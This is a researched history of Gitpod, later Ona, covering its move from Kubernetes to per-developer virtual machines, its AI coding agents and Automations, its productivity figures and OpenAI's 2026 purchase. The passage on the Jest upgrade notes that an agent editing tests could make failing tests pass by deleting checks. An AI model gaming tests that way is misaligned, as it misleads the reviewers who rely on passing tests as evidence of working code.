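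Landgraf expected money to stay expensive for at least three years. He planned to use the new capital to make Gitpod less dependent on investors and to bring profitability "within reach".

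## Leaving Kubernetes and moving into customers' clouds, 2024 to 2025

In January 2024, a year after the layoffs, Gitpod's engineers began to replace Kubernetes, which had run its environments from the start. The new system, Gitpod Flex, entered early access on 1 October 2024, and Moyal answered existing customers' questions about it in *Gitpod Flex in Early Access*. Within weeks, Weichel and the engineer Alejandro de Brito Fontes explained the move in *We are leaving Kubernetes*. By then Gitpod reported 1.5 million users, twice the sign-ups it had reported two years earlier, and regularly ran thousands of environments a day.

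### What Kubernetes does, and why Gitpod chose it

Kubernetes automatically assigns containers to machines, called nodes, within a group called a cluster. An operator describes the desired result, for example three copies of a web shop's server, each with one processor core and two gigabytes of memory. Kubernetes finds nodes with enough room and starts the copies in pods. Small control programs then keep comparing the description with what is running and correct any difference. If a node fails, they start new copies elsewhere. Shoppers notice little, because the copies are interchangeable and the orders are stored in a database.

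Weichel and de Brito Fontes recalled that Kubernetes had seemed ideal for Gitpod because it could grow with demand, already handled containers and had many add-on tools. Gitpod ran it on Google's cloud, which it chose for its connection with Kubernetes, according to *Building CISO-approved agent fleet architecture*, a 2025 conference talk by Lou Bichard, who worked with customers as Gitpod's field CTO.

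But development environments are not interchangeable. Each one holds edits not yet saved to Git, open terminals and perhaps a half-finished debugging session. It may idle for twenty minutes and then compile at full speed. Its developer also expects to install system software in it, which no operator would let a visitor do on the shop's web server.

### Sharing processors and memory

Gitpod put several environments on each node to share the cost. Suppose a node has 16 processor cores and hosts ten environments, each allowed up to four cores. That works while two or three developers are compiling. If eight compile at once, they need 32 cores, and everyone on the node notices a lag when typing. Engineers call this the noisy-neighbour problem.

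Linux can cap the processor time a container gets in each short interval. A container that uses up its share waits for the next interval, and Linux counts these waits. Gitpod's engineers installed a program on every node to read the counts and adjust the caps from second to second. But a count rises only after an environment has run short of processor time, so the program couldn't predict when a developer would need more.

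Processes inside one environment also competed for resources. A heavy build could starve the VS Code server in the same container until the developer's editor lost its connection. The engineers tried giving the server and the command line a higher priority. But depending on its settings, Linux applied that priority to everything the server had started, including the compiler causing the problem. Kubernetes 1.26 later added its own way to allocate resources while programs run, which could replace Gitpod's program on each node but might be slower. De Brito Fontes and Weichel (2025) reported in *Development Environments on Kubernetes*, a talk for the Kubernetes community's European conference, that this did not solve the problem either.

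Running short of memory is worse than running short of processor time, because a program crashes instead of slowing down. Memory is also expensive in the cloud, and reserving a fixed amount for each environment would have left much of it unused, so Gitpod's engineers wanted to promise environments more memory in total than a node had. At first, a shortage meant killing some user's processes. Kubernetes 1.22 added support for swap space, which lets Linux move rarely used memory to disk. This worked well and is the clearest success in the engineers' account.

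### Disks and start-up time

An open Gitpod environment felt less responsive when the disk took longer to complete each small read or write. How quickly an environment started depended on how much data the disk could move per second, since Gitpod first had to unpack the environment's image or restore its backup.

The engineers tried several kinds of storage, including fast local drives joined into one (RAID 0), network disks, and Kubernetes' own mechanism for requesting a disk. According to InfoQ's *Gitpod Flex* (2024), none was best on speed, reliability and flexibility together. Joined local drives are fast, for instance, but one failed drive destroys the data on all of them. Gitpod also had to copy an environment's files off a local drive to keep them after the environment stopped. These backups and restores used so much of the disk's capacity that neighbouring environments could stop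 working. A fixed limit for each environment solved this problem but also prevented environments from using spare capacity.

Start-up time was hard to reduce. An image containing a full set of developer tools can exceed 10 gigabytes once unpacked, which takes more than ten seconds to copy at a gigabyte a second. Gitpod tried downloading common images to every node in advance, building them into the nodes' disks, and arranging them so that different images shared as many parts as possible. It also started empty placeholder pods when users were opening environments at a high rate, so that Kubernetes would add nodes before they were needed.

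Sharing stored files between environments on the same node sped up their start less than Weichel and de Brito Fontes had hoped. Files still had to be moved into place before anyone could work. Keeping environments running in reserve would have avoided the wait but would have cost far too much. The two engineers seldom gave figures for their results, so it is hard to judge how much time their work saved.

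### Wide powers on a shared machine

Security required Gitpod's most elaborate engineering. Developers want to install packages, run Docker and sometimes start a small Kubernetes cluster. On Linux, this normally requires root, the account with unrestricted permissions. Containers on a node share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a user with real root powers in one container has a much better chance of breaking into the others, which on Gitpod held strangers' projects.

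Gitpod's engineers used a Linux feature called user namespaces to give developers what looked like root access. Linux identifies users by number, and root is number 0. A user namespace can map user 0 inside a container to, say, user 100,000 outside it, who has no special rights. The developer can then install packages, but someone who escapes from the container has only an ordinary user's rights on the node. They had built this for Kubernetes 1.22, before Kubernetes introduced its own version in 1.25.

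Files carry their owner's user number, so Gitpod had to translate those numbers as well. One tool for this was too slow, so the engineers chose another, shiftfs, although parts of the Linux world had already abandoned it. Docker needed permission to configure networks, which would have let users interfere with the node's own network, so the engineers built a second network inside each container. They also put a small program in front of the component that starts Docker's containers, to remove settings the node would have refused.

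This let users do what they wanted, and Gitpod had offered Docker and system packages since 2021. But some tools still failed in the restricted environment, and each new Kubernetes release could require changes to Gitpod's additions. The engineers also tested micro-VMs, slimmed-down virtual machines such as Amazon's Firecracker, for their stronger isolation. Micro-VMs added overhead, and InfoQ noted that Gitpod would have had to convert its container images to use them. Weichel and de Brito Fontes concluded that Kubernetes could meet all their requirements, but that securing and operating it took too much work.

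### The customers who had to run it

The commercial reasons were at least as strong. As long as Gitpod ran Kubernetes itself, its own engineers dealt with the difficulties. But banks, drug companies and healthcare firms wanted to keep their source code on infrastructure they controlled. People also used the hosted service's free computing time to mine cryptocurrency, Bichard said.

Customers who used the self-hosted edition had to run Gitpod on Kubernetes themselves. They asked Gitpod to support their particular versions of Kubernetes, and a customer might need two or three people, or a whole team, to keep the installation running. Those employees' salaries offset part of the value of the time Gitpod was supposed to save. Gitpod also lost touch with the people who ran its software, and some of them failed to get colleagues to adopt it.

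The next version for large customers, which Bichard called the substrate, ran in the customer's own account while Gitpod managed it from outside. Gitpod supported only Amazon Web Services (AWS) so that it no longer had to handle every customer's set-up. Bichard considered this an operational success. But each installation still needed two Kubernetes clusters, which were hard to install and expensive even when few people used them, and better processor scheduling would not have changed that.

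### Gitpod Flex: one request, step by step

Gitpod runs Flex's control plane, a central service it calls the "management plane", while runners create and manage environments. Flex dropped the Kubernetes cluster but kept the ideas of describing the desired result in writing and having control programs bring it about. On AWS, the runner is a single container that costs less than ten dollars a month, not including the environments it creates.

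Suppose the web shop has become a large company with its own AWS account. An administrator first installs a runner there, using a template that lists the components AWS should create. Moyal claimed in *Runners* that this takes about three minutes. Bichard gave the same figure but warned that the administrator may spend much longer finding out who in the company owns the network and can assign part of it.

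A developer then wants to fix the postal-code fault from the first section:

1. The developer logs in to the dashboard, picks the repository, a branch and a size of machine, and asks for an environment. The control plane checks who the developer is and whether company policy allows the request.
2. It passes the request to the runner in the shop's account. Users, runners and environments each have their own identity, and only the control plane may issue the tokens with which they prove it, as Weichel explained in *How we built it*.
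3. The runner has AWS create a virtual machine of the chosen size in the shop's private network. Ona uses EC2, Amazon's standard service for renting such machines.
4. The environment receives the shop's code and the secrets it needs, and builds a container from the project's configuration file, with Node.js 20 and the libraries. PostgreSQL and the shop's web server start.
5. The developer connects an IDE and works on that machine. Tests run there, and so does the database.
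6. The disk survives when the developer stops the environment, but not a rebuild, Ona warns, so any tool worth keeping belongs in the configuration file.

Each developer now has a separate virtual machine, so the container no longer has to isolate developers from one another. It remains because it gives every project a standard, written set-up. Gitpod had replaced its own format with the open Dev Container format, which Weichel said was the change users had voted for most, according to DevClass' *Gitpod discontinues “journey of experiments, failures and dead-ends” with Kubernetes*. The company later used the same design to run AI agents.

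### What the vendor can see

| In the customer's account, with a runner there | On the vendor's control plane |
|---|---|
| Source code and build results | User identities and logins |
| Passwords and keys for the code host | Organisation settings and policies |
| Secrets that projects use | Identifiers needed to coordinate runners |
| The environments and their disks | The dashboard and programming interface |

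Ona's *Architecture Overview* describes this separation as letting customers choose between convenience and control. Customers who use Ona's cloud get the same two parts, with the runner on Ona's machines.

Bichard described the information on the vendor's side as user IDs and other metadata that was not personally identifying and that customers would hardly mind losing. This slightly understates its sensitivity, because a service that handles logins must tell employees apart, and a record of who opened which environment and when can reveal something about a company's work. However, someone who stole this information would not get the source code.

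A takeover of the control plane would be more serious than a leak. The control plane issues the tokens and instructs the runners, so an intruder might be able to start environments in customers' accounts without first stealing any code. The damage would depend partly on the permissions the customer had given the runner in AWS.

### The argument over Kubernetes

The engineers published their account shortly before KubeCon, the main Kubernetes conference in North America, and it drew a lively response. In a Hacker News comment that InfoQ reproduced, a user called datadeft argued that Gitpod should never have considered Kubernetes for this job, recalling that Kubernetes's designers had in mind a mixture of quick requests and long background jobs. A cluster can move quick requests between machines and rerun background jobs after a failure, but somebody would notice if it did either to a developer's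 open session.

This blames Gitpod's choice more than Kubernetes, and Weichel and de Brito Fontes had already conceded much of it. They recommended Kubernetes for ordinary applications and wrote that they had learned the difference "the hard way". They disagree with datadeft mostly about how obvious the mismatch was at the start. Kubernetes ran Gitpod's service for six years, which suggests that the choice was workable despite the problems it caused.

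DevClass pointed out that some of the complaints, such as complexity, apply to ordinary applications too. Cloud providers sell managed Kubernetes to relieve customers of that complexity. Weichel replied on Hacker News that these services help but impose restrictions, such as on the Linux kernel version, and don't solve the problem of handling storage. The kernel version mattered more to Gitpod than to most companies because its fake root account depended on recent kernel features.

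In February 2025, Aradhey and Farr (2025) announced in *How we improved GKE volume attachments for stateful applications* that Google's managed Kubernetes service could attach and detach network disks up to 80 per cent faster. That would shorten some of the waits Gitpod described, but it would not help with unpacking a 10-gigabyte image or with a neighbour's backup on a local drive.

GitLab offers a more direct comparison because it built a similar product, Workspaces, on Kubernetes. According to GitLab's *Workspaces ADR 002*, its engineers chose Kubernetes because they wanted to support every public cloud and let customers supply their own machines, and because GitLab already had software that connected to it. Kubernetes may well be the better choice for a vendor with many customers who have their own clusters. Even so, GitLab's *Workspaces on CI Runners BETA* describes a planned second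 version that would start environments through the runners GitLab uses for automated tests. GitLab intended to switch to that version completely if it went well.

In a reply to Gitpod titled *We're isolating Kubernetes*, an engineer at the software company Edera agreed that Kubernetes does not isolate workloads by default, but argued that a company can keep Kubernetes and add the protection underneath. Edera sells container isolation software, so it had an obvious interest in the argument. Gitpod's customers would also still have had to run clusters with this approach.

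In an online presentation, Weichel also anticipated the objection that going from pods back to virtual machines might look like "moving back in time". He answered that virtual machines offer much stronger security than any container and give each developer separate processor and memory resources. Gitpod had also found that it could not shut down a shared machine when one developer logged off, because another was still working. The drawback of separate machines is that other developers can't use an idle developer's spare capacity.

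With Flex, Gitpod also gave up the main practical advantage of Kubernetes, which had let the old product run, in principle, in any cloud. At launch, Flex ran at scale only on AWS, and its desktop version required a Mac. DevClass reported that this frustrated some users. Gitpod promised support for Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Ona's later documentation lists runners for Google Cloud.

### The end of Gitpod Classic

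The company now called its Kubernetes-based product Gitpod Classic, and at first planned to retire it by 1 April 2025. But Gitpod did not yet host a cloud version of Flex, and an individual who paid by the hour was unlikely to set up an AWS account just to edit a project in a browser. Classic was still running after the April deadline.

On 30 April Gitpod made the new architecture generally available, including to large customers on its Enterprise plan, and dropped the name Flex, calling the product Gitpod again. Gitpod's *Naming is hard* (2025) promised a plan called Core for that summer, which would run on machines hosted by Gitpod and replace the pay-as-you-go version of Classic.

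Gitpod gave final notice on 2 September, as it was changing its name to Ona. Pay-as-you-go customers had until 15 October, about six weeks, to move. Ona's *Gitpod Classic PAYG sunset on October 15th* (2025) warned that after that date they would not be able to log in or start an environment. Enterprise customers agreed separate dates with their account managers. Gitpod later confirmed in the description of its public code that the pay-as-you-go service had ended on schedule.

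Ona did not transfer anything automatically. Customers had to open new accounts, re-enter their secrets and project settings, and save any work that existed only in Classic. Ona supplied a command, `gitpod env migrate`, that converted the old configuration file, `.gitpod.yml`, into two new ones. For the web shop, the choice of image would go into a Dev Container file, and the instructions to install the libraries and start the server would go into an automations file. Ona redirected the old "Open in Gitpod" buttons to its new site, but bookmarks to individual environments stopped working.

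Customers who migrated lost some features. In a migration guide dated 25 September, Ona (2025) listed prebuilds and support for the code host Bitbucket as "coming soon" and environment sharing as unsupported. In place of prebuilds, Ona reused parts of earlier container builds, which saves less time. Customers who ran GitLab on their own servers now needed the Enterprise plan.

The new machines were larger and cheaper. An environment could have up to 32 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes in Classic. Ona advertised savings of up to 66 per cent. That figure compares a Classic machine with up to four cores, at 36 cents an hour, to a two-core Ona machine with the same memory, at 12 cents. Ona's four-core machine cost 23 cents an hour, about a third less than the Classic one, and had twice the memory.

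Customers also lost some choice about where to run the software. In April, Gitpod described Core as available hosted or self-hosted. By September, only Enterprise customers could run environments in their own cloud. Ona's *AWS runners* states the same restriction.

Open-source projects that had included Gitpod in their contributor instructions also had to update them. GitLab had used Gitpod to let outside contributors work on its code without installing everything locally. In GitLab's *Remove Gitpod support*, an engineer proposed deleting all Gitpod configuration and documentation from the contributors' kit after 15 October and ruled out supporting Ona as a replacement.

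## September 2025 to May 2026: Gitpod becomes Ona and turns to AI agents

Gitpod changed its name to Ona on 2 September 2025 and began to sell AI agents along with the environments they work in. It had probably used the name before, since its product updates from the Gitpod period mention an agent called Ona that examined a large customer's repository, wrote the configuration files for an environment and kept rebuilding it until it worked. The company's blog had turned to agents months earlier. Ona's index of posts lists one from June 2025 on why agents need infrastructure and one from July on running several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, side by side.

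The company also changed its account of its founders. In *Full Website Content*, a file meant for AI systems, it named Landgraf and Weichel as co-founders, said it started in 2020 and asked those systems not to present the Gitpod-era founding team as the current one. That may be why some reports of the sale left out Efftinge, Eysholdt and Köhnlein.

### Landgraf's argument about the IDE

Ona (2025) wrote in its announcement, "IDEs defined the last era. Agents define the next." Landgraf argued that engineers would type less and spend more time deciding what to build and reviewing the agents' work. The IDE, which is designed for typing code, would then no longer be the centre of their work. They would need a place to assign tasks, follow several agents at once and check the results, which the company called "mission control".

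Landgraf did not expect the IDE to disappear. Ona still offered VS Code in the browser, and users could take over an agent's work in a desktop IDE at any time. The argument also fit the company's position since 2022 that its business was environments, whatever editor people used. If agents wrote most of the code, they would need those environments more than people did.

Kent Beck, who had invested in Gitpod in 2022, wrote an essay in support. Beck described a process in which an engineer states an intention, agents make the changes and a person reviews them. The core skills then become understanding changes and keeping several tasks going at once. Ona (2025) recommended the essay in its newsletter and called Beck a power user, without mentioning the investment. Neither Beck's summary nor the announcement addressed the obvious problem that agents can produce changes faster than people can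 read them.

Some users were unhappy. InfoQ's *Gitpod Rebrands to Ona* quoted one who lamented that Gitpod was "now a generic AI agent" and asked why the company had not launched a separate product. Another accurately described Ona as a layer of agents on top of the existing environments. InfoQ compared Ona with GitHub's Copilot and Codespaces, but OpenAI's Codex was a closer rival because it had been running tasks on remote machines since May 2025. In its own comparison, Ona described Codex as a tool for individuals that used OpenAI's infrastructure, and itself as a product for organisations that could run in the customer's cloud account.

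### Environments, agents and guardrails

The company divided its product into three parts. One of them, Ona Environments, consisted of the cloud development environments that Gitpod had rebuilt in 2024. They ran on the same virtual machines, with runners and a control plane, and used the same two configuration files. They already had access to the code host, databases and package stores. Other software could create them through an API, so an agent did not have to wait for a person to do it.

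Ona Agents were coding agents that worked inside these environments. A developer could give them instructions in a chat window, from a phone or from VS Code in the browser. Teams could save an instruction as a short command for everyone to use. Ona's front-end developers liked a command called `/review-like-mads`, presumably named after a colleague whose reviews they wanted to copy. Agents could also reach outside tools, such as the task tracker Linear, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software.

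Ona Guardrails were controls for large customers, included only in the Enterprise plan. They let administrators decide who could access which projects, forbid certain commands and log what people and agents did.

Customers could rent the environments without using Ona's own agent. As Ona explained in a later notice to customers, they could run others there, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool or the open-source OpenCode.

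### One upgrade, from instruction to pull request

Suppose the web shop tests its code with Jest, a JavaScript testing library, and wants to upgrade from version 29 to 30. A developer opens Ona in a browser, picks the repository and asks for the upgrade, pasting in Jest's release notes. Ona creates a fresh environment from the project's configuration files, as it would for a human developer. Node.js 20, the libraries and PostgreSQL are in place before the agent starts.

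The agent writes a to-do list, which the developer can change while it works. It reads AGENTS.md, a file where the team has recorded its conventions for coding agents. Then it changes the Jest version number, installs the new version and runs the tests. Some fail because Jest 30 no longer accepts `toBeCalled`, an old name for one of its checks. The agent replaces it with `toHaveBeenCalled` throughout and runs the tests again. When they pass, it saves the work to a new branch and opens a pull request.

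The developer reads the diff, then merges it or asks for changes. If something looks odd, they can open the environment in an IDE, with the files and tools as the agent left them, rather than recreate the fault on another machine.

Passing tests are weaker evidence than usual here because the agent edited the tests, and it could have made a failing test pass by deleting the check. Kingland, which manages data for financial firms, had a partial safeguard for a similar problem. Its enterprise architect, whom Ona identified only as Patrick, let the agent clean up either the test files or the production files, but never both in the same task. The web shop's reviewer can apply the same rule to see quickly whether the upgrade has changed the shop's own code, but someone still has to look for deleted checks.

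Kingland did this same upgrade with Ona, and Ona publicized the result. Patrick estimated that it took "about 15 to 30 minutes of actual engineering interaction", against perhaps four or five hours for an engineer working alone. Ona summarized this as a migration "completed in 30 minutes vs 5 hours" and then as "10x faster migrations". But Patrick counted only the time the engineer spent on the upgrade, not the agent's running time, and he compared it with a guess at how long an engineer would have taken alone. The figures also come from a single upgrade. Engineers' time is expensive, so the saving may well have been real, but "10x" is too precise for the evidence.

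### Which models customers could use

Ona announced that large customers could choose their own models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex or private connections. Bedrock and Vertex run AI models, including other companies' models, in Amazon's and Google's clouds. But customers using Ona's own agent were mostly choosing who hosted the model, because the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. Ona's 2025 instructions for Bedrock called for Claude Sonnet 3.7 or later, and in April 2026 Ona still supported only Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Vertex.

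Ona automatically moved customers on its own cloud to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then to Opus 4.5 for new sessions, and later to Opus 4.6. Administrators at larger companies changed the model themselves for each runner.

Ona wrote in its September announcement that Ona Agents had "quickly surpassed Claude Code" among its own engineers. Both products ran on Anthropic's models, so any advantage must have come from the harness (the program around the model) or from the environment. The announcement included a chart of one week's activity on GitHub, so "surpassed" may mean only that Ona's engineers were using their own agent more.

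Ona also overstated how private the arrangement was when it told customers that their code and prompts "never leave your network". One of the options it listed was a direct connection to Anthropic, which would send them outside that network. Kingland avoided this by using Claude through Bedrock in its own AWS account.

Ona had built its agent on Claude, which made it dependent on Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. This became a problem in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would withdraw access. By November, Ona required customers who used its agent in their own cloud accounts to have access to OpenAI's models.

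### Short-lived environments that keep their state

In 2025 Ona advertised its environments as "ephemeral by design", saying that each was created for one task and then destroyed, which left attackers no lasting target. In June 2026 OpenAI described the same technology as "secure, persistent environments". The two descriptions are compatible because an environment's disk is kept when the environment stops, but Ona's documentation shows that the 2025 wording was exaggerated.

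Ona's *Persistent storage* lists what is kept when a machine stops, including edits not yet saved to Git, installed tools and command history. A test that was running has to start again. Rebuilding the container keeps the repository but replaces most other files, unless the team has marked them to be kept.

Ona keeps an environment for a time after the task is done. According to Ona's current documentation, it archives a stopped environment after three days without use, and the user can still restore it. On the Core plan for individuals and small teams, Ona deletes the archived environment four days later. Enterprise customers can keep archived environments longer or permanently, although their administrators can set a maximum age of between one day and six months.

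The company recommended that users delete an environment when the work was done, but they had to do this themselves or leave it to the timers. Ona now recommends this mainly for agents and suggests that people keep their environments for longer work.

For example, an agent might start a large migration on Monday night. An engineer opens the environment on Tuesday, asks for changes on Wednesday and merges the result on Thursday. All of this happens on the same disk, which the engineer then deletes. Keeping the disk that long is a security risk. Patrick told Ona that the best protection was not to keep environments "alive for long enough to get compromised", and a disk kept for a week may hold source code and credentials the whole time.

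### Automations

On 19 November 2025 Ona introduced Automations, which start work on a schedule or in response to an event. Until then, every task had begun with somebody typing an instruction. Ona made Automations available to all paying customers on 19 February 2026.

Ona aimed its agents at software maintenance. In the January newsletter (Ona, 2026), Bichard guessed that generating code was "what, 3% of the work" at a large organisation and that the rest was maintaining what already existed. Landgraf (2026), in *Ona Automations*, put security fixes, library updates and migrations at up to 30 per cent of engineering time. Neither gave a source, but maintenance suits agents because it is repetitive and a machine can check much of it.

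Users choose when an automation runs, which repositories it runs on and what it does. Its steps can be prompts for the agent or ordinary commands. Combining the two is useful because a command does the same thing each time, while a model may not. Suppose the web shop wants to get rid of libraries with known security flaws. At eight on Sunday evening, the automation runs a scanner that lists the affected libraries. The agent upgrades them and fixes anything the upgrades broke. These steps repeat until the scanner finds no more affected libraries, and the automation has a pull request ready by Monday morning.

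The model's opinion of its work does not determine when this job is finished. An empty list of flaws shows only that the known ones are gone, so the shop also needs tests that would catch a broken checkout page.

Landgraf described several other uses at Ona and its customers. One automation took a well-defined task from the backlog at 8:00 each morning. Another picked up new faults at 9:30 from Sentry, a service that collects errors from running programs. For migrations, such as updating old Java code to a newer version, Landgraf suggested migrating ten repositories every Sunday night. At that pace, a company with 300 repositories would need 30 weeks, but its engineers would have only ten batches of changes to review each Monday.

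Bichard presented "review and merge" as the last of four steps, but human review was not always required. One of Landgraf's examples used a tool called Knip to find and remove unused code. It had automatic merging switched on, so changes could enter the main code without anybody reading them. Bichard also had Ona review pull requests that Ona had written. This can catch slips, but two runs of the same model may well miss the same mistake.

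Landgraf cited the payments company Stripe as evidence that the approach worked at scale. Stripe's agents, called Minions, wrote more than a thousand merged pull requests a week. Ona (2026) explained in its February newsletter that Stripe's engineers already had cloud environments with the full code, tests and credentials, and that adding agents took little more. That supports Landgraf's case for environments, but it also shows that a company with Stripe's resources could do without Ona, because Stripe had built its own environments. Ona knew it was competing with customers' own engineers. In January it had published a post titled *Don't build a coding agent sandbox yourself*.

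### What the productivity figures measure

Ona published several figures on how much of its code the agents wrote. Some appeared in the announcement of the new name and others in Weichel (2025), *Ona best practices*, published the same day. More followed in Landgraf's February post and, in June 2026, on an Ona sales page, *Transform your SDLC into a software factory*.

| Published | Figure | What Ona counted | Whose work, and when | Source |
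|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | 60% | Merged pull requests that agents co-authored | Ona's own, 25 August to 1 September | Ona |
| 2 September 2025 | 72% | Lines of merged code that agents contributed | Ona's own, same week | Ona |
| 2 September 2025 | 75% | Lines changed | Ona's own, "for weeks" | Weichel |
| 2 September 2025 | More than double | Pull requests merged per week | Ona's own, over ten weeks | Weichel |
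| 2 September 2025 | Fourfold | "Throughput", undefined | Unnamed customers, no period given | Ona |
| 19 February 2026 | 89% | Merged pull requests that agents authored | Ona's own, previous 80 days | Landgraf |
| June 2026 | 83% | Pull requests that agents co-authored | Not stated | Ona |

The 60 and 72 per cent figures cover one week at a company that had built the agent and had a strong incentive to use it. "Co-authored" can cover anything from a few lines to the whole change. Line counts can also mislead, because one library upgrade can rewrite thousands of lines in the file that records exact versions, and Ona did not say whether it excluded such files. The 89 per cent figure is better evidence of regular use because it covers the period from about the start of December, though it also describes only Ona.

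Weichel supported the claim that output had doubled with a statistical test (p < 0.001). If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The test does not show what caused the difference. Weichel mentions no comparison group in the summary, and a team that starts splitting its work into smaller pieces will also merge more pull requests.

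The fourfold rise among customers is the least supported figure. Ona did not identify the customers, explain how they measured throughput or say how many of them had reported the rise. When it brought its agents to Google's cloud, it promised "up to" four times the productivity. By June 2026 Ona's *Bring coding agent power to every team* advertised a "400% productivity increase across our customers", which literally means a fivefold rise. InfoQ repeated the September figures and attributed them to Ona, so its article does not confirm them.

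All these numbers count code that went in. None shows whether the software had fewer faults afterwards, or how long people spent on reviews.

### Customers, revenue and the growth of 2026

Kingland was the customer Ona described most fully. It had given its developers ready-made virtual machines for their laptops, but these were slow, and a broken set-up could set a developer back two days. Patrick said Kingland chose Ona mainly to get new people started faster. The agents were an addition, and Kingland first used them for jobs where mistakes were easy to spot or did little harm. For instance, when Kingland began to require an explanatory comment on every method in a 15-year-old Java program, developers gave the agent examples of good and bad comments, let it run and checked its comments.

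Ona did not name its biggest customers. In September 2025 it wrote that it served "America's largest banks", leading European pharmaceutical companies and top Asian sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. In June 2026 Landgraf mentioned "the oldest bank in the US", one of Europe's largest pharmaceutical companies and one of Asia's largest sovereign wealth funds, with "many others". Ona's *Talk to sales* from September 2025 lists BNY, a New York bank, as a customer, along with Shelter Insurance, the trading firm GSR, Kingland and the education company Pearson, but Ona did not say there that BNY was the bank Landgraf meant. It is also unclear whether the European pharmaceutical company was the "top-5 pharma company" that Landgraf quoted in February, which credited Automations with 90 to 95 per cent of the work on a task.

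Most of the customers Ona named became customers before it offered agents. The June 2026 page gives starting years for six. EquipmentShare dates from 2023, and GSR, Pearson and the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown date from 2024. BNY joined in 2025 and was listed by the time Gitpod became Ona. Only Vanta, which sells compliance software, joined in 2026. Companies choose which logos to display, so this is not a full record, but it fits the account of one unnamed customer, which told Ona it had bought cloud environments for thousands of outside developers and only later moved on to agents.

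Ona claimed in its announcement that it had "quadrupled Enterprise ARR" in the previous quarter compared with a year earlier, and that it had signed "a near 8-figure contract". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is the yearly value of current subscriptions. Ona gave neither the starting amount nor the currency, and the ARR claim leaves out individuals and small teams, whose old service Ona was about to close. Existing customers spending more could account for much of the growth in revenue.

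The contract was worth a little under ten million, the point where eight-figure sums start, over a period Ona did not disclose. Even spread over three years, it would bring in about three million a year. Dealroom had estimated the whole company's revenue at under a million euros in each year to 2023. If that estimate was roughly right, this one contract could account for a large part of the fourfold increase, and Ona depended heavily on the customer that signed it.

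For 2026 the company published a measure of use instead. Landgraf wrote on 11 June that weekly agent sessions had grown 13-fold since the start of the year, or doubled about every six weeks. The company again gave no starting number. It also became easier to run many sessions in that period, because Automations can start them automatically on hundreds of repositories, and a session counts whether or not its result is any good. Ona claimed two million developers in September 2025 and gave the same total when it announced the sale.

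## June 2026: OpenAI agrees to buy Ona

OpenAI and Ona announced the sale on Thursday, 11 June 2026, without giving a price. At the time, Ona's newest product, its agent, ran on Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

### Landgraf's account of the talks

In Ona's announcement, Landgraf described how the deal came about, and nobody else involved seems to have done so publicly. Three months earlier, he wrote, a sale "was not on my mind". Customers were using the agents more and more, he enjoyed running the company, and he "did not become an entrepreneur to join another company". He changed his mind after conversations with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its core products; and the Codex team. Landgraf wrote that each conversation made him and his team more excited, until they were convinced that they had to do it.

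He gave two reasons. The first was what the two companies could offer customers together. Ona had the environments, while OpenAI had the models, a more polished product and "a scale of research and distribution we could never reach alone". The second was that he felt a connection to OpenAI's mission, and he praised the company for choosing "empowerment and opportunity over fear and obligation". He didn't say who had chosen fear, but he may have meant Anthropic, which often warns about the dangers of AI. If so, he overstated the contrast. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning about AI risk while hurrying to sell shares to the public.

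Landgraf was writing for customers and staff on the day of the news, and he didn't say who first suggested a sale, whether anyone else made an offer, or what the investors wanted. He also didn't discuss Ona's finances. The company seems to have raised no money since November 2022, and it was now competing with cloud agents from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which supplied its models. Those would have been good reasons to sell even if the conversations had been uninteresting, and Landgraf came close to saying so in his remark about research and distribution.

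### What the two companies promised

OpenAI wrote mainly for organisations that might buy Codex. It promised to free Codex from "a single device or active session", so that users could close their laptops, check on the agent from elsewhere, redirect it and review the result. It also promised to let agents work inside a customer's own cloud. Sottiaux said Ona would make Codex easier to deploy for customers with the highest standards of trust and scale. OpenAI gave no dates for these changes.

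Both companies had users other than programmers in mind. OpenAI planned to use Ona's technology for "software and knowledge work", and Landgraf quoted a customer who no longer thought of Ona as a tool only for developers, because it could also produce diagrams and presentations. Landgraf wrote, without giving a basis for the figure, that the world had "at most 1%" of the software it needed, and that people without much technical background would create much of the rest.

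Ona said it would keep supporting existing customers "under our existing commitments" until the closing. Landgraf added that customer care would remain the company's guiding aim, with far more resources behind it. But neither he nor OpenAI said whether Ona would continue as a separate product after the closing, or for how long. In June, customers could therefore be fairly sure that their current arrangements would hold until the closing, but they could not know what they would be able to renew. By contrast, when Astral, a maker of Python tools, agreed to join the Codex team in March, its founder wrote that OpenAI would keep supporting Astral's open-source tools after that deal closed.

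### The terms and the missing price

OpenAI agreed to buy all the shares of Gitpod, Inc., according to MLex's *OpenAI-Ona deal sparks regulatory review in Australia* (2026), which summarises a notice from the Australian competition regulator. The closing depended on "customary closing conditions", including regulatory approvals that the companies didn't list. Until then the companies would stay separate, and afterwards Ona's staff would join the Codex team. The companies did not disclose the price or whether OpenAI would pay in cash, its own shares or both.

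The companies did not disclose the price, and it does not seem to have appeared in any official document by early December 2026.

OpenAI's securities filings are the obvious place to look for details of the purchase. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially on Monday of the same week, 8 June, for a share listing. A confidential filing lets the American securities regulator comment on a draft prospectus before investors see it. OpenAI would have to publish the prospectus before selling shares, but it was in no hurry to list. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in November the company's president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready in 2027. By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

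Even a published prospectus may not give the price. American rules require separate accounts only for purchases that are large compared with the buyer, and a company can report its smaller purchases as a single sum. *OpenAI to Acquire AI Agent Cloud Platform Ona* (Bowden, 2026) reports that investors had recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Even if OpenAI had paid $1 billion for Ona, that would have been about 0.1 per cent of its value.

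German company records are unlikely to show the price either. Tech Times' *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Run Codex Coding Agents for Hours* (2026) identified Ona as Gitpod GmbH, the company in the Kiel register, but the Australian notice concerned Gitpod, Inc. The German company is probably a subsidiary of the American one. If so, OpenAI bought the parent's shares, and the German register would not show what it paid for them. The subsidiary's 2026 accounts are not due until 2027 and would not normally include the price.

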